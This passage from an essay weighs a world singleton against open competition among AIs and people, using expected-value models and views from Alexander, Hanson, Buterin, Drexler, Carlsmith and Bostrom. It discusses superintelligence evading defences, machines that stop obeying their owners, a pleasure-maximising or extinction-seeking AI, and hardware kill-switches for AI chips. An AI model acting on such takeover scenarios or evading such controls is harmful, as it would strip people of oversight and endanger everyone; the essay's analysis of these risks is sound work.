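
A rough model shows how these dangers weigh against the danger of competition. Let the best future that people could achieve have a value of 1, and a future with nothing good or bad in it a value of 0. Competition keeps a share *c* of the best value. A singleton achieves all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise does harm *h*, so its expected value is *p* − (1 − *p*)*h*. The singleton is better if

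*p* − (1 − *p*)*h* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > (*c* + *h*) / (1 + *h*).

The value of *h* is 0 if a failed singleton leaves a universe without value, perhaps one full of paperclips, and 1 if it creates a tyranny as bad as the best future is good. The table gives the probability of success a singleton would need.

| Value kept by competition | *h* = 0 | *h* = 1 | *h* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
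| 0 | 0% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 65% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 80% | 96% |

In the first column, the choice depends entirely on how bad competition is. Someone who agreed with Alexander that competition would eventually destroy everything people value should accept a singleton at almost any odds. In the last column, that belief hardly matters, because the same person should still want a 91 per cent chance of success. Much of the disagreement about singletons may therefore be about how bad a failed one would be, even when people seem to be arguing about competition.

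Nobody knows the real numbers, and they depend on how hard a good future is to achieve. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers the possibility that a future's value is the product of several factors. If there were ten, such as freedom, happiness and the treatment of animals, a future that got each one 90 per cent right would have about 35 per cent of the best possible value. If a singleton got nine fully right and ignored the tenth, the future would have no value. On this view, it would be hard for either competition or a singleton to do well.

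However, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that a narrow target is not always hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them. This seems to favour a singleton, since it can aim at a good future and competition as a whole cannot. But a singleton aims at whatever its makers thought was good, and if nobody can correct it, they cannot learn from failures as engineers learned from crashes.

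### What the comparison leaves out

The model treats *p* as a fixed number, but it depends on how the singleton comes about. A world federation that took a century to negotiate would probably have a higher *p* than a junta with an automated army. A race might favor the founders who are most willing to seize control of the world, and they may be the least suitable to hold it.

The model also leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a design for a singleton is sound, in which case *p* is 0.9, and a 20 per cent chance that it has a hidden flaw, in which case *p* is 0.1. Let *c* be 0.3 and *h* be 1. The overall chance of success is 74 per cent, above the required 65, and building the singleton now has an expected value of 0.48. But if ten years of research would reveal whether the design is flawed, people could build the singleton only if the design was sound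 and stay with competition otherwise, raising the expected value to 0.70. Waiting would be better unless the chance of losing everything in those ten years exceeded 31 per cent.

There is a case for delaying a singleton, because people can go from competition to a singleton later but probably could not go back. That case holds only while people can still set one up. They may lose that ability once colonists have left for other stars at great speed, or once companies have handed over their factories and armies to machines that no longer obey them.

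### Where the positions differ

The model compares two options, and several people have proposed others. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that defend people. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wants many limited AI systems instead of one general agent. The investor Marc Andreessen and the effective accelerationism movement instead want faster development with few restrictions.

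| Position | What it favours | Premise on which it turns |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | A friendly AI with authority over everyone | Competition will destroy nearly everything people value |
| Hanson | Competition under ordinary law | Descendants with different values are acceptable, and a world authority would decay |
| Land | Competition without limits | Intelligence is good in itself |
| Andreessen and many effective accelerationists | Fast development with few rules | Markets will go on serving people |
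| Buterin | Faster progress in defence | Defence can become easier than attack |
| Drexler | Many limited AI systems | Great capability does not require a single agent |
| Carlsmith | Wariness of both competition and control | Neither the harm of competition nor the need for a ruler is certain |

Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) borrows Land's idea of a machine made of technology and capital but insists that this machine is "not anti-human". It cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create and that the rest goes to society. This is good evidence that innovation has served people well. But people received that benefit mostly as customers, through lower prices and better products, so we can infer little from this about an economy in which most of the customers are machines. Andreessen also calls deaths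 that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He is right that people die because of delay, but the argument is weaker if hurrying might kill everyone.

Some effective accelerationists go further and claim to follow the thermodynamic will of the universe. Carlsmith replies that if the universe has such a will, it is for entropy, which increases without our help. He adds that very few accelerationists would accept all of Land's conclusions. Most think growth is generally good and that nobody has shown them a serious risk, so better evidence could change their minds.

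Buterin's proposal, which he calls d/acc, would reduce the need for an authority by making attacks fail. Suppose each person with a new virus infects three others. If better ventilation, ultraviolet lamps and a vaccine each cut transmission by 40 per cent, that number falls to about 0.65 and the outbreak dies out, without anybody having to watch every laboratory. Better cryptography could similarly protect computers from hackers. The proposal is attractive because these defences are worth having even if the larger fears turn out to be wrong. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, which, unlike a virus, could study the defences and look for a way round them.

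Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get nearly all the benefits of superintelligence from separate services. One system could design a drug, another could look for flaws in the design, and a third could compare it with the alternatives, while none of them had any long-term goal. If this works, there may be no machine that could become a singleton. But the systems would have to remain independent, and their owners would be tempted to connect them, because a company whose systems pass work directly to each other will be faster than one whose staff read every report.

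Hanson doubts that people are entitled to keep the future as they would like it. Every generation has had descendants whose values would have shocked it, and he thinks that much of the fear of AI is fear of this kind of change. He also argues that large organisations tend to decay with age and do limited harm because younger ones replace them, but nothing could replace a world government. The argument about decay is a strong objection to singletons run by people. The argument about changing values is harder to accept, because later generations still loved their children and enjoyed music, and nothing guarantees that machines will.

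Carlsmith discusses Alexander's gardener in a series of essays on otherness and control, and objects that Alexander "will risk Stalin, at least substantially". Alexander described the choice between tyranny and uncoordinated competition as a hard problem, then chose a ruler for the whole universe. Carlsmith thinks this conclusion depends on several unanswered questions, including how much of a disadvantage goodness is in competition and how well intelligent agents would coordinate without a ruler.

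Carlsmith also notices that people who fear AI often use insults that apply to themselves. They call the machine voracious because it wants all the universe's resources for its own purposes, but some of them want the same resources for theirs. They can answer that their purposes are better, which may be true. But nearly everyone who seeks absolute power says this, and he thinks political traditions such as pluralism and checks and balances are partly a response to what happened when people believed such claims.

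### Whether a greater intelligence deserves to replace us

Some people would instead let machines have the future because the machines would be better than us. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them, not resist it. Greater intelligence is a poor reason by itself, since a brilliant child does not deserve her less intelligent neighbour's house. Carlsmith asks those who would favour the machines for their strength whether they would also welcome self-replicating grey goo that ate their mothers.

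A better argument is that the machines might be much happier than we are, or might produce far more happiness. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes this seriously and considers what would happen if morality required us to maximise the balance of pleasure over suffering. A machine that followed this morality might turn the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. It would probably kill everybody, because human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom replies that we could give almost the whole universe to this project and keep only the Milky Way. Hedonium could still fill a hundred billion galaxies, while people and animals flourished in ours for billions of years.

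Bostrom says that someone who chose this compromise could still place great weight on morality. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees. He argues that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant to it, just as a murderer cannot excuse himself by pointing out that more than seven billion people are still alive. Keeping the Milky Way might mean that 10^24 beings thrive there instead of 10^45 even happier ones. By the standard Bostrom has assumed, that would be far worse than all the crimes in history combined.

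Haggstrom is right if each additional happy being adds as much value as the one before. If the value of happiness has an upper limit, and a hundred billion galaxies of happy beings come very close to it, the last galaxy adds almost nothing and Bostrom's compromise is a good one. Bostrom's example assumes a morality without such a limit, so he has to say that he would sometimes put people ahead of morality, and he more or less says so. Haggstrom admits that he too prefers to keep the Milky Way.

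He also imagines a darker case in which the same morality leads a machine to conclude that every conscious life contains more suffering than pleasure, even though most of us think otherwise. The machine would then try to kill every conscious being and leave the universe empty. Handing over everything on the strength of one moral theory would be risky because nobody knows which theory is correct. The compromise protects people if this theory is wrong, and it gives up only about one part in a hundred billion of the value possible under that theory.

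Alexander argues that blind competition could never produce this compromise and would not leave us even one galaxy. He compares it to rats competing to fill an island, which do not set aside a corner where a few of them can make art, and to cancer cells, which do not spare the lungs because the body needs oxygen.

Sparing the Milky Way would put an agent at almost no competitive disadvantage, though, because giving up a hundred-billionth of the universe would barely slow its growth. But every agent would have to spare it. If a million independent agents each had a 99.9999 per cent chance of leaving it alone, the chance that all of them would is only 37 per cent. Nature reserves need wardens for the same reason, even though most people are happy to leave them alone. So even a very small preserve would need either its own defences or an authority that could keep intruders out.

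### An authority that can only say no

A singleton could enforce only a few background conditions and let different societies continue within it, as Bostrom suggests, so that they could learn from each other. People could then still escape a bad law by moving to another country, unless the law was one of the few that applied everywhere.

Such an authority might do much better than either option in the simple model. Suppose *c* is 0.3 because competition has a 50 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth 0, and is otherwise worth 0.6. Now suppose a limited authority could prevent all such catastrophes, but has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny with *h* at 1. Its expected value would be

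0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.44.

A full singleton would need a 72 per cent chance of success to beat this. The limited authority would remain better than competition as long as its chance of becoming a tyranny was below about 19 per cent. It would also have to be effective, because if it prevented only half of the catastrophes, its expected value would be about 0.305, hardly better than having no authority.

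It may be impossible for an authority to be both effective and limited. Yudkowsky illustrated the power needed to stop every rival with the example of destroying the world's graphics processors, and Carlsmith asks what else somebody with that much power could do. The essay *Singleton* similarly argues that a world government would reduce most of the risks to humanity's survival, but that a stable tyranny able to watch everyone would itself be one of them. A rule limiting surveillance to the search for germ laboratories would be easy to repeal.

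A safer approach is to build the limit into the equipment. In early 2025 Buterin suggested that large AI chips could contain hardware that stops them from running unless three international bodies all sign a new authorisation every week. Each authorisation would apply to every chip or none, so nobody could switch off a rival's data centres while keeping their own running. The system would give these bodies no power over what people believe, whom they elect or where they live. Buterin thought it could cut the world's computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two in an emergency.

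Any one of the three bodies could stop the chips by refusing to sign. Whether this is the right rule depends on which mistake is worse. The results below assume that each body independently makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time.

| Bodies that must agree to a halt | Chance of halting when there is no emergency | Chance of not halting in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | 0.1% |
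| Two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three | 0.1% | 27% |

Buterin's rule makes it very likely that the chips will stop in a real emergency, but it also lets a single body threaten to shut down the world's AI to get what it wants. Requiring two bodies to agree to a shutdown would make blackmail much harder and would still rarely miss an emergency. This assumes that the bodies make mistakes independently. If one country controlled all three, or if they all relied on advice from the same AI model, requiring a second body to agree would add little.

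No switch of this kind would stop a germ weapon, and somebody would have to ensure that no factory made chips without one. Each further danger might require another power, until the limited authority had become a full singleton. One way to resist this is to require evidence before adding each power. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes Bostrom as saying that the case for global surveillance is only about as strong as the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. The same test could apply to particular technologies, so that a proven danger from AI would justify control of chips but not cameras in everyone's home.

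Alexander could object that a limited authority would leave the slower traps in place. Firms would still compete, and agents that cared only about growth would still increase their share of wealth. But in the earlier calculation, these pure competitors needed about 963 years to own half of all wealth at a 5 per cent return, so people would have time to find a remedy and revise it if it failed. Growth could become much faster, though, and a few steps would be hard to reverse, above all the launch of colonies that nobody could catch. An authority that wanted to keep the future open would have to control those launches too, even if it left nearly everything on Earth alone.
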